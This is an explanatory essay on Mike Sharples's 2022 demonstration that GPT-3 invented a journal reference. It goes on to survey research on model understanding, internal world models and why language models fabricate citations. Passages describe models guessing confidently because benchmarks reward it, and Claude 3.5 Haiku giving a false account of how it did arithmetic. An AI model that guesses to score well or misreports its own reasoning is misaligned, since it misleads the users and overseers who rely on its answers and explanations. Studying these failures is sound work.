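# Mike Sharples on fabricated references, false fluency and trust in language models

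## Sharples's GPT-3 essay and the reference that did not exist

A language model is a computer program that can write because it has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. From the start, readers have found false statements in what these programs write, including citations to articles and books that nobody wrote. Mike Sharples, emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University in Britain, gave an early and widely read demonstration of this problem. In May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, he had GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, write a short student essay. The essay read well, but it relied on a study he could not trace and a journal article that, as far as he could tell, did not exist.

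Sharples had by then worked on computers and writing for some forty years. He told Furze, in *Interview with Mike Sharples*, that he took his PhD at Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence in the late 1970s, on cognition, computers and creative writing, and designed tools to help children develop as writers. At Sussex University in the 1980s he worked on a "writer's assistant", which never got very far. He later recruited a doctoral student, Rafael Pérez y Pérez, whose program MEXICA generates stories about the ancient inhabitants of Mexico using an explicit model of how people write, which researchers can inspect and alter. The two talked for about twenty years about writing a book together, and wrote it during the pandemic. *Story Machines: How Computers Have Become Creative Writers* came out in July 2022. The essay test was a by-product of the book. Sharples (2022) recalls in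 *Automated Essay Writing* that he was looking for ways to promote it when he realised that students could use story generators to write their coursework. His Twitter thread about this drew 43,000 engagements.

### How a language model writes

Crawford (2022), in *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, explains for lay readers that GPT-3 learned by guessing missing words in sentences. A second process compared each guess with the real word, and the connections in the network shifted slightly depending on the result. This happened billions of times, over books, articles, conversations and social media posts.

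Writing puts the same skill to use. The program splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The model then picks one token, usually with some randomness so that it does not always choose the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It does this several hundred times to write an essay. Because each choice involves chance, the same opening words can lead to a different essay every time. Sharples compares GPT-3 to the text completer on a mobile phone, except that the phone uses the previous few characters and GPT-3, by his figure, uses the previous 750 words.

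The program generates text without looking anything up. After the words "In a review of this research," a surname and a year in brackets are a very likely continuation, because academic prose goes that way, and the program can supply a likely surname and year whether or not they belong to a real publication. False model output presented as fact is usually called hallucination. A fabricated reference is a hallucinated citation to a work that does not exist. This is different from citing a real work with the wrong page numbers or for a claim it does not contain, but a reader cannot tell which error has occurred without trying to look up the work.

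### The essay

Sharples (2022) published his test on a London School of Economics blog on 17 May. He had used OpenAI's Playground, a web page where anyone with an account could enter text and have the program continue it. His subject was learning styles, the idea that people differ in how they learn best, some by listening, others by seeing or doing. The idea is popular in schools but disputed among researchers. He typed "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because" and used the standard settings for GPT-3's Davinci engine, except that he set the maximum length to 2000. This was an older version that OpenAI had trained to continue text, although a newer one trained to follow instructions was already available. He reports that the essay he printed was the first attempt, which matters because the best of twenty attempts would have shown much less.

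GPT-3 produced an essay of about 400 words with a heading in the middle. The first paragraph argues that critics must ask how experience and environment shape a person's learning style. The second gives a brief history of "learning modalities", with auditory, visual and kinesthetic learners. The essay then cites "Dunn and Dunn (1997)" as a review of the research that found no support for the idea that people have one dominant mode of learning. According to the essay, students fell into one category under one kind of teaching and another under a different kind. It says a follow-up study found much the same, and that older students fitted several modalities while younger ones tended to fit only one. The essay concludes that people are flexible in how they respond to teaching.

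The text stopped there, with a citation but no list of sources. Sharples typed the word "References" at the end and resubmitted it all, and GPT-3 added one entry: R. Dunn and K. Dunn, "Learning styles: Research and practice", *Journal of Research in Education*, volume 7, issue 2, pages 139 to 151. The body of the blog post leaves out this second step and credits GPT-3 with both the headings and the references. Sharples described the step in a reply to a reader and again in his August article. The omission makes the test look slightly more spontaneous than it was, but GPT-3 had already produced the damaging material, which was the two names, the year and a set of detailed findings, before he asked for any reference.

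GPT-3's essay seems passable. Sharples called it graduate work in May and undergraduate work in August, when he rated it as mediocre to good, though very short. Two plagiarism detectors each scored it as more than 95 per cent original. He credits it with a coherent argument, which is a little generous. The opening assumes that students have learning styles and asks where they come from, while the evidence in the middle is supposed to show that no style is dominant. The essay also describes the Dunns' publication as a review of other people's research in one sentence and as an experiment of their own in the next. A tired marker could miss both slips. Sharples cites a small exercise by the website EduRef.net in which college professors graded essays without knowing that GPT-3 had written some of them. GPT-3 earned a C in research methods, where the human writers got a B and a D, and a B minus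 in law, but it failed creative writing.

The essay was passable and cheap. Sharples's estimates of the cost of an essay vary from one US cent to fifty, but at the price he cites, six cents for roughly 750 words, this one cost about three cents.

### Checking the reference

Sharples checked the reference. The authors exist and did publish on learning styles, but he reports that they did not publish in the journal named, that the journal had no issue 7(2) in 1997, and that he could find no study by them claiming that learning styles are flexible. He concluded that GPT-3 had made up both the reference and the research behind it, and he attributed this to the program having no model of the world to check its words against.

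Sharples hardly presses the most persuasive part of the case, which is that Rita and Kenneth Dunn were leading advocates of learning styles. With Gary Price they developed the Learning Style Inventory, which identifies a student's preferences. Human eSources' *Learning Style Reference Materials*, a bibliography of research around the Dunns' model, lists editions of the inventory from 1975 to 1996. It also lists "Bias over substance", a 1990 article in which Rita Dunn replied to a critical report on teaching by modality. In 1999 the Dunns were still producing material to train teachers in the approach, in *The complete guide to the learning styles inservice system* (Dunn and Dunn, 1999). GPT-3 had attributed a refutation of the theory to two of its best-known champions, and it is hard to believe that they published one in 1997 and carried on as before. The essay's claim that preferences can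 shift is less outlandish. Price wrote a newsletter piece in 1980 on which elements of learning style are stable and which tend to change, so the idea was familiar in the Dunns' own circle. GPT-3 could have cited real critical reviews, such as Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004), *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning*, which examined thirteen of the most influential models.

The check of the journal is less reliable. GPT-3's entry names the *Journal of Research in Education*. The May blog post has "a journal of Research in Education", which could mean that title or be loose phrasing. But Sharples (2022), in *AI now writes essays*, a June reworking of the post, refers to a journal titled "Research in Education", and so does the August article. *Research in Education* is a separate journal, once published by Manchester University Press. Finna's *Research in education*, an entry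 in a Finnish library catalogue, dates its first issue to May 1969. It came out twice a year, and ISSN's record of its move to another publisher in 2015 shows the new publisher starting at volume 95. At two numbers a year from 1969, the 1997 issues would be about numbers 57 and 58. So that journal had no 7(2) in 1997, as Sharples says, but it is not the journal in GPT-3's reference.

The other journal is American, the Eastern Educational Research Association's *Journal of Research in Education*, which began print in 1991 according to a library record. At one volume a year, which fits the numbering of later issues, 1997 is volume 7, so GPT-3's volume number was right for the year and only the issue number is in doubt. The library record describes the journal as appearing twice a year, which would allow for a second issue. But the contents pages for 1999, 2000 and 2001 are each labelled "Fall"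 with no issue number, so there may have been just one issue a year in that period. None of the three lists an article by the Dunns. A search for the 1997 contents, which would settle the question, turned up nothing.

So Sharples's conclusion is very probably right, but his published proof of it is incomplete. If a 1997 article by the Dunns did turn up in volume 7, the reference would be real, and the essay's fault would instead be citing it for something it almost certainly does not say, which is still serious.

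In a July version for *Times Higher Education*, *Original essays written in seconds*, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez (2022) state that the Dunns "published no study of learning styles in 1997". This goes further than the evidence, since it is much harder to establish than the absence of one article. The Human eSources bibliography cannot confirm it, because the entries under Rita Dunn's name alone run at several a year and then stop at 1996, when it seems more likely that the compiler stopped than that she did. The bibliography also lists a study of learning-style strategies with low-achieving city pupils, which Rita Dunn co-wrote, as "in press" at the *Journal of Educational Research*. As the list was ending in 1996, that study could easily have come out in 1997. The claim may be true if it covers only studies by the two Dunns together. The narrower wording of the August article, that no study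 with this finding could be found, is the one to rely on.

### GPT-3 as marker and as researcher

Sharples next had GPT-3 assess the essay it had written. He pasted in the text, added "Here is a short assessment of this student essay:" and let the program continue. The result reads like a kindly tutor's report. It describes the essay as well organised and says that it "makes a clear argument and supports it with evidence from research". Its only criticism is that the essay leaves out the implications for teaching, and the next sentence excuses this because the essay is only a brief overview. Nothing in the assessment suggests that the evidence might be false.

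Sharples thought GPT-3's review was reasonable as an assessment of the essay's surface. It was hardly a fair test of whether GPT-3 could detect an invented source, since the program could not search for one and the prompt asked for a short assessment, not a check of the sources. People can miss invented evidence too. One comment beneath the blog post praises the essay's "well-organized and evidence-based argument", a few screens below Sharples's explanation that the evidence was invented. The August article reports a more telling result. Sharples asked GPT-3 whether a human or a computer had written the essay, and it correctly answered that a computer was more likely. But it gave much the same answer about the introduction to one of his own well-cited papers, so its answers were no use for telling the two apart, however sensible its reasons sounded.

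He also had GPT-3 write a longer piece, a 2,200-word "academic paper" that took less than five minutes to produce. He picked the title of a real paper at random from the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, had GPT-3 write three alternative abstracts from the title alone, and chose one, which described a review paper. He then added the heading "Introduction" and let the program continue, and did the same with "Discussion" and "References". The references were neatly formatted in American Psychological Association style. Finally, he gave the program only the abstract and asked for a new title.

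Sharples doubted that the generated paper would get past an editor's first reading, but offered it as an example of what journals could soon expect in large numbers. A person chose the abstract and set the order of the sections, as a dishonest author would also do. Sharples doesn't say how many of the paper's references were real. He told Furze that the academic articles he had generated were full of inaccuracies, with invented studies and references, and he told Crawford that the discovery had shocked him. These are a careful observer's impressions and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

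The learning-styles essay can't provide one either, because it is a single sample from a single model. One reader, Clare, commented under the post that she had tried the same prompt and got nothing close to it. Her first results might have passed for the work of a 14-year-old. After she reset everything and copied Sharples's maximum length, GPT-3 produced only one paragraph, which said that research had found no evidence for learning styles. Another reader also got no more than a paragraph. Sharples suggested that Clare was using the newer, instruction-trained version, and advised her to go back to the older one or ask explicitly for an essay. She did not report back. Her paragraph appeals to unnamed research and cites nobody, so it contains no false reference.

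The invented references were much easier to reproduce than the essay. A later commenter asked for citations on several other topics and reported getting only plausible fakes. Sharples put a fuller version of the same essay question in his 2023 slides, *Generative AI and academic writing*. DEFI's *There's lots of talk about ChatGPT helping students to cheat* describes a similar trial with ChatGPT, by a writer who learned only afterwards that Sharples had run one earlier. The writer requested reading lists on a range of subjects and searched for the items in Google Scholar, Scopus and Eric. A few were genuine journal articles, but the writer could find almost none of the rest.

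## Do fluent models understand what they write?

Sharples attributed the invented reference to what GPT-3 lacked. He claimed that a language model has no inspectable model of how the world works, that it cannot reflect on what it has written, and that it does not care whether what it has written is true. His articles, interviews and slides tend not to separate these three claims, but any one of them could be right while the others are wrong.

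### Sharples's three claims

Sharples's argument depends mostly on his claim, in the August 2022 article, that systems like GPT-3 have "no internal inspectable model of how the world works" against which to judge their own output. He cites GPT-3's developers, who had listed its lack of contact with video or physical interaction as a limitation. Researchers call such contact grounding, which connects words to things outside text. The developers made a milder claim than Sharples, writing that these models "lack a large amount of context about the world", which allows that they have some.

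Sharples was used to programs such as MEXICA, whose model of writing is open to view. He told Furze that a researcher can take a part out of such a program and see how the writing changes, which nobody can do with a human brain. On a strict reading of "inspectable", then, he claims only that GPT-3 has no world model in a form that the program or a person could check a sentence against. In the same interview he goes further and says that the new systems have no internal model of the world and no representation of causality, and that they can't understand what they are writing. The transcript is automatic and unreliable in places (it has him calling many of the generated texts "just simply accurate", when he plainly meant the opposite), but he makes this point over several sentences. In his 2023 slides he returns to a narrower claim, "no explicit model".

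Writers reflect on a draft by rereading it, but GPT-3 never went back to change a token. Sharples told Crawford that text generators were fundamentally limited as novelists by a short attention span and an inability to judge whether what they had written made sense. He expected later transformers to have longer attention spans, but thought they might need the help of a symbolic program to revise their work.

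Sharples told Crawford that a generator "doesn't know or care" whether its text is honest, decent or accurate, and that OpenAI's filters for bad language did not change this. The August article calls such systems "amoral", which differs from immoral because an amoral writer has no standards to violate. Their makers built them to continue text and imitate style, and Sharples reminded Furze that nobody had designed them to be accurate.

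Together, the three claims make a better argument than Sharples explicitly sets out. An honest scholar doesn't invent sources because she has some idea of what others have published, checks her sentence against it, and cares whether the two match. If GPT-3 did none of these things, its true references were as much a matter of luck as its false ones, and better prose would not have made them more reliable.

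### How his view changed

In 2022 Sharples told Furze flatly that these systems did not understand, but by June 2023 he was less sure. In *Towards Social Generative AI for Education* (Sharples, 2023), he takes a standard account of how people learn and asks which parts of it a system such as ChatGPT can perform. He writes that it acquires surface knowledge in training and can transfer its skills from one subject to another. He calls it "controversial" whether it also acquires deeper functions, such as understanding mathematics or inferring what its users are thinking, and he takes no side.

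Sharples still denies that language models can reflect, but he now means that they lack a long-term memory and cannot consolidate knowledge from each conversation. This differs from the deficiency he described in 2022, since a person with amnesia can still spot a mistake in the paragraph she has just written. The same paper describes how Anthropic trained its model Claude by having a model criticise and revise its own responses in the light of written principles. This looks very like judging whether a text is decent, which the 2022 article said such systems could not do, but Sharples does not remark on the apparent conflict.

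Sharples's concept of care changes most. He now defines it as "not an emotion but a commitment" to meet one's responsibilities with respect and empathy, and directs it at the needs of a learner rather than the truth of a text. He calls generative AI "intrinsically careless and uncaring", then devotes a section to how developers might embed care in it, which would be hopeless if the lack were intrinsic. The definition is still useful because a commitment shows in conduct, so one can at least look for it, while an emotion is hard to detect from outside. Sharples also asks that the participant be accountable, but it is much less clear what that would mean for a program that has nothing to lose.

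The paper also borrows a broad definition of mind from Gordon Pask, a pioneer of AI in education, who counted as a mind any language system that gives rise to thought, feeling or behaviour once set in motion. Sharples notes that this includes theatre scripts and political manifestos as well as language models. Having a mind in this sense doesn't show that ChatGPT understands what it writes, since a manifesto also qualifies without understanding its contents.

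Sharples is more categorical in his slides of the same year, where he calls generative AI "a language model, not a database or reasoning system". He also notes that GPT-4 could interpret images and that ChatGPT could search the web and run Python programs, so the confinement to text that he had cited in 2022 was already ending.

These are his last known statements on the question, and his interest then moved to what schools and universities should do. Sharples (2024), in *Generative AI and Education*, still uses the learning-styles essay, but presents the technology as one that arrived in education unplanned and led by students. He recommended the social AI paper again on Bluesky in October 2024, and in July 2025 he summed up his new article in *Theory Into Practice* there as a case for a systems approach to AI in education. The topics listed for the Edufuturists podcast *Learning as Conversation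 with Professor Mike Sharples* (2025) include AI tutors, assessment and the role of teachers.

### Can text alone teach meaning?

In a 2022 survey of 480 language-model researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could someday, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent did not. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) cite the survey in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. They suspect that there may be more than one kind of understanding, and warn that tests made for people can mislead when a machine takes them. Their example is BERT, an earlier language model that came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments by exploiting cues such as the word "not". When researchers removed the cues, its performance dropped to chance.

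The best-known case for the 49 per cent comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. To understand is to get from the expression to the intention:

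M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with the intent it expresses. A system trained only on E has no such pairs to learn from. They argue that it is learning the wrong thing, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages without ever seeing what they are about, then cuts the cable and takes over one end of the conversation. It does well at small talk, but then the remaining islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out an answer.

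Bender and Koller supply an argument for Sharples's point about grounding, but it shares a weakness with his. The people who wrote the text did see bears and sticks, and the way bears and sticks behave shaped what they wrote. Whether a learner could recover some of that structure from enough text is a question about learning, which a definition of meaning cannot settle. Bender and Koller could reply that structure is still not reference, since the octopus might work out that sticks are longer than they are wide without knowing what a stick is. That seems right, but it concedes that the octopus might learn how things relate to each other, which is much of what a writer needs to know to check a sentence.

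Their conclusion also applies only to systems trained on form alone, and they allow that other kinds of data could supply some meaning. Developers have since trained models on images, sound and the results of running programs the models wrote. The argument may still be correct about GPT-3, but it no longer applies to the leading models.

### World models inside networks

Finding out whether a network has recovered structure from text requires looking inside it. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins, David Bau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a deliberately simple world, the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from millions of games, without giving it the rules or any information that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

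That might have come from surface patterns, so they trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time. They then altered the internal activity as though a disc on the board had changed colour, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows that the network was using the information. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the board was even easier to read when the probe was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

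Sharples had told Furze that a researcher could change part of a symbolic program and watch the effect, and here researchers were doing the same to a transformer.

Othello, with its 64 squares and exact rules, is much simpler than the world, but something similar occurs in full-sized models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, which the sentence didn't mention. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. The model had combined two stored facts through an intermediate step that the researchers could find and change.

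Other studies, however, suggest that a network can make accurate predictions with a poor internal model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen, Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others. Performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Peter Chang, Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they adapted it to predict the forces involved, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formulas that best described those answers made no physical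 sense and varied with the sample of data.

Both sets of findings can be true. Networks do form internal representations of what their data is about, but these are often piecemeal, working in common cases and failing in unusual ones. So Sharples's phrase to Furze, "no internal model", is too strong. "No explicit model" is more accurate, because researchers need special tools to extract a network's representations, a few at a time, and nobody can yet read through a large model's representation of the world the way one can read the rules of MEXICA.

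### Reflection and indifference

In 2023 the claim about reflection still had good support. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen, Swaroop Mishra and colleagues had models review their own answers to reasoning problems without any hint about whether the answers were right. The reviews tended to make the results worse, because the models changed correct answers to wrong ones.

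A change in training led models to revise their work, in the ordinary sense of the word, and this revision improves the result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) describes giving a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding it when the final answer was right. Nobody showed it how to work through the problems. Over the course of training it wrote longer and longer workings, in which it stopped, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

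It is less certain that such a model knows what it is doing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, but its internal activity showed one process estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. A model can therefore check an answer usefully and still give a false account of how it reached that answer. People do this too, but it limits what a reader can learn by asking a model to explain itself.

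In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater (2024) make a philosophical argument similar to Sharples's remark that generators don't care about truth. They take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Bullshit is "hard", in their terms, when the speaker means to mislead people about his aims, and "soft" when he doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit because its purpose is to produce text that looks human. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world but sometimes misperceives it, whereas ChatGPT produces true and false sentences by the same process.

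They are right about the process, but the label is more doubtful. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) disputed it in the same journal, in *Cut the crap*. One difficulty is that indifference is normally the attitude of someone who could have cared, which is why we don't call a thermometer indifferent to the temperature. If ChatGPT has no attitudes, calling its output soft bullshit only means that the process behind it does not aim at truth, and whether that is so depends on how its developers trained it. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded correct answers. A model trained in that way does not care about truth as a conscientious scholar does, but its training steered it towards true answers, at least in subjects where a computer can mark them.

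### What an invented reference can prove

Sharples inferred from the false reference that the language model lacked a model of the world. This assumes that a writer with a world model would not have invented the reference, which is false of people. A student who understands photosynthesis well may still guess at a date in an exam. Sharples himself told Furze that humans can generate inaccurate text too. Accuracy does not show understanding either, since a library catalogue can list only real books without understanding any of them.

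Sharples's explanation also does not fit this particular error well. Nobody could deduce an article's volume and page numbers from an understanding of how the world works. A writer who can neither remember them nor look them up has to leave them out or make them up. The bibliographic details are therefore good evidence that GPT-3 did not check its output and was not a database, but they are little evidence of whether it understood what it wrote. The body of the essay is better evidence, because it has the Dunns refuting their own theory, which someone who understood the debate would have found odd. Even that is evidence only about one model's grasp of one subject in 2022.

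### The proofs of 2026

The 2023 slide's claim that generative AI is not a reasoning system has held up worst. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. About 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a plausible but invalid step is rejected.

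A proof leaves little room for false fluency. One invalid step makes it fail, whereas a student essay can survive a bad paragraph, and a new result cannot be copied from an old paper. A system that produces hundreds of such results is reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever goes on inside it. This is true even though it made no progress on most of the 4,000 problems, since mathematicians make no progress on most open problems either.

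The proofs are also evidence against the claim that language models cannot reflect. To find a long argument that is correct, a system has to discard many that aren't, so it needs some way to tell them apart. An outside checker such as Lean may do part of that work. If so, the credit belongs to the combination and not to the network alone, and the combination resembles the joint neural and symbolic systems that Sharples hoped for. The sign error shows that the checking can fail.

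The mathematical results barely affect the claim about a world model. A reasoner can go further in mathematics than in any other subject without knowing anything about bears, taxis or the people who study learning styles, and a correct proof does not make the network that found it any easier to inspect. The proofs also do not show whether a model cares about what it writes, because a proof is valid whatever its author's attitude to it. Nor do they establish understanding in a richer sense than reasoning. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for some sixty years, and hardly anyone thought that EQP understood algebra. OpenAI's model is harder to dismiss, because it works across many fields from problems given in a prompt, while EQP searched for one kind of proof from axioms that a person had typed in. But the mathematical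 results do not show whether a model that can prove a theorem also knows which articles exist.

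## Why models invent references, and whether tools have fixed it

In the August 2022 article, Sharples thought OpenAI was unlikely to build tools to check GPT-3's accuracy, because the company was interested in artificial general intelligence and not in education. He thought other companies might sell tools that checked generated references or added genuine ones, but that these would not fix what he considered the "fundamental limitation" of programs like GPT-3, the lack of an inspectable model of the world. For that he looked to research on explainable neural networks and on neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit rules or representations that people can inspect. He had told Crawford in May that such hybrids would eventually check their output and include relevant references, but that this would take "a step-change in AI development".

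Whether language models will keep inventing references depends on why they do it. If they do it because they have no model of the world, a reference checker only hides the fault, but if the cause is narrower, ordinary engineering might remove most of the problem.

### Rare facts and rewarded guesses

The main rival explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They attribute different problems to each of the two stages of training.

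In the first stage a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so more text makes the model better at it. But nothing about a person predicts her birthday, and nothing about an article predicts that it starts on page 139. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones, and prove that a model which is bad at the second must also be bad at the first:

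err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. The term err_sort is the share of statements that end up on the wrong side when the model's own probabilities are used to separate true statements from random but plausible falsehoods, in a mixture containing half of each. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies, which the usual training keeps small.

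It follows, as a rule of thumb, that a model's error rate on facts without a pattern should, after the first stage, be at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), uses models' references to non-existent articles as its opening example of the problem. Volume and page numbers are much like birthdays in having little pattern.

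The second stage is supposed to turn this imitator into a useful assistant, and here Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance gains nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess now scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6, and a model with probability p of being right should answer only if

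p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, if p > 0.75

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The older model scores higher if only correct answers count. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would score −201 per hundred questions, against −56 for the newer one. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0, so by that standard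 even the newer model answered too readily.

The mathematics of the first stage is solid and fits the 2022 essay well, since the details of a journal article are the sort of fact that follows no pattern. The argument about tests is weaker because it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment, and the two OpenAI models differ in more than how they were graded. It also understates developers' responsibility, because a company can penalise wrong answers in its own training whatever the public tests reward.

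Even so, this is a better account of invented references than Sharples's, because it predicts where they will occur. It also conflicts with his view of the cure. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know", though it would have almost no model of the world.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

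To decline a question it can't answer, a language model needs some way to detect that it lacks the information, which Sharples thought such models didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the same 2025 study that traced how it worked out the capital of Texas. When someone asks about a person, activity that leads to a refusal is on by default, but a familiar name suppresses it. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer about a made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially switched on the activity that familiar names normally trigger, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

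One of their examples is close to Sharples's. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, although it could not recall his papers. "Dunn and Dunn" is also a familiar name in the literature on learning styles, and GPT-3 may have failed in a similar way, although nobody has looked inside it to check.

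So Sharples's general claim that these models cannot judge what they write is too strong. But the signal is crude. Before the model writes anything, the signal registers whether a name is familiar, which is much less than checking whether a finished sentence is true.

How people phrase a question also affects whether such signals appear in the answer. DEFI Cambridge describes an early trial in which ChatGPT replied that all its references were real articles. Later, the writer pasted in one of its lists and asked for a piece on students and fake references. ChatGPT described two items as definitely real and questioned two others. The writer was impressed, but one of the questioned titles, on generating language with adversarial networks, belongs to a real 2017 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues. ChatGPT had given the paper the wrong author and then questioned whether it was real.

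### Three kinds of error, and Sharples's repeats

That mistake shows why a single rate of "hallucinated references" can mislead. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error: works that do not exist, real works cited with wrong details such as the author or year, and misattribution, where a real work does not say what the text claims. A reader can still find a work cited with the wrong page number with a little effort. Misattribution is the hardest to catch because only reading the source reveals it.

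Sharples's own repeats of the learning-styles essay contain all three. In January 2023, in *Plagiarism Past, Present, Future*, he showed a new GPT-3 essay with four references and labelled it as containing an invented research study and a fake paper. "GPT-3 invented a research study because I asked it to", he explained, since he had now asked for references and evidence in his prompt. This is closer to the guessing explanation than to his own, though in 2022 GPT-3 had cited the Dunns without being asked for references or evidence.

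The fake is almost certainly "Kiger, Lomax and Ross (2018)", supposedly a comprehensive review. The other three entries are garbled versions of real publications. Pashler and colleagues did review the evidence on learning styles, but in 2008, not 2009. The book on dynamic testing is real, but GPT-3 reversed the order of its authors, Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko, and dated it 2008 instead of 2002. James Keefe did publish the definition that the essay quotes, in 1979, but the title in his entry matches, almost word for word, that of a 1987 report by Charles Claxton and Patricia Murrell.

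Later that year Sharples showed two more essays, both in answer to a prompt for 500 words at master's level. The slides do not identify which model wrote each one. The first essay again has four references and the same two labels. The fake is presumably "Gurung (2004)", whose title calls it a response to the journal that supposedly published it. The other three are real and have the right details, but the essay misreports two of them. It describes a two-page commentary by Rohrer and Pashler as a meta-analysis, which is a statistical pooling of many studies. It also states that Pashler and colleagues concluded that teaching to learning styles might do harm, when they concluded that good evidence for it was lacking.

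The eight works listed in the second essay are all real, and their details are correct. One is the critical review by Coffield and colleagues that GPT-3 could have cited in 2022. The essay still has faults that a human student might commit. It cites Kolb and Gardner without listing them, and it describes the 2008 review as a meta-analysis. Sharples put no warning labels on this essay. The test was easy, because the eight works are among the best known in a much-discussed field, but GPT-3 had failed in the same field about a year earlier.

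### Measured rates

Larger samples show a similar improvement, with big differences between models. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) describes the baseline study from 2023, in which Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, compared with 18 per cent of GPT-4's.

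In 2025 Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o on mental health, in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They checked references more thoroughly than most, looking through the relevant issue of the journal when searches for the title and authors in several databases found nothing. According to Naser, GPT-4o invented 6 per cent of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, as the theory of rare facts predicts. The default version of GPT-5 did fairly well on orthopaedics. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of its 2,736 references, or 7.1 per cent, were invented, although fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

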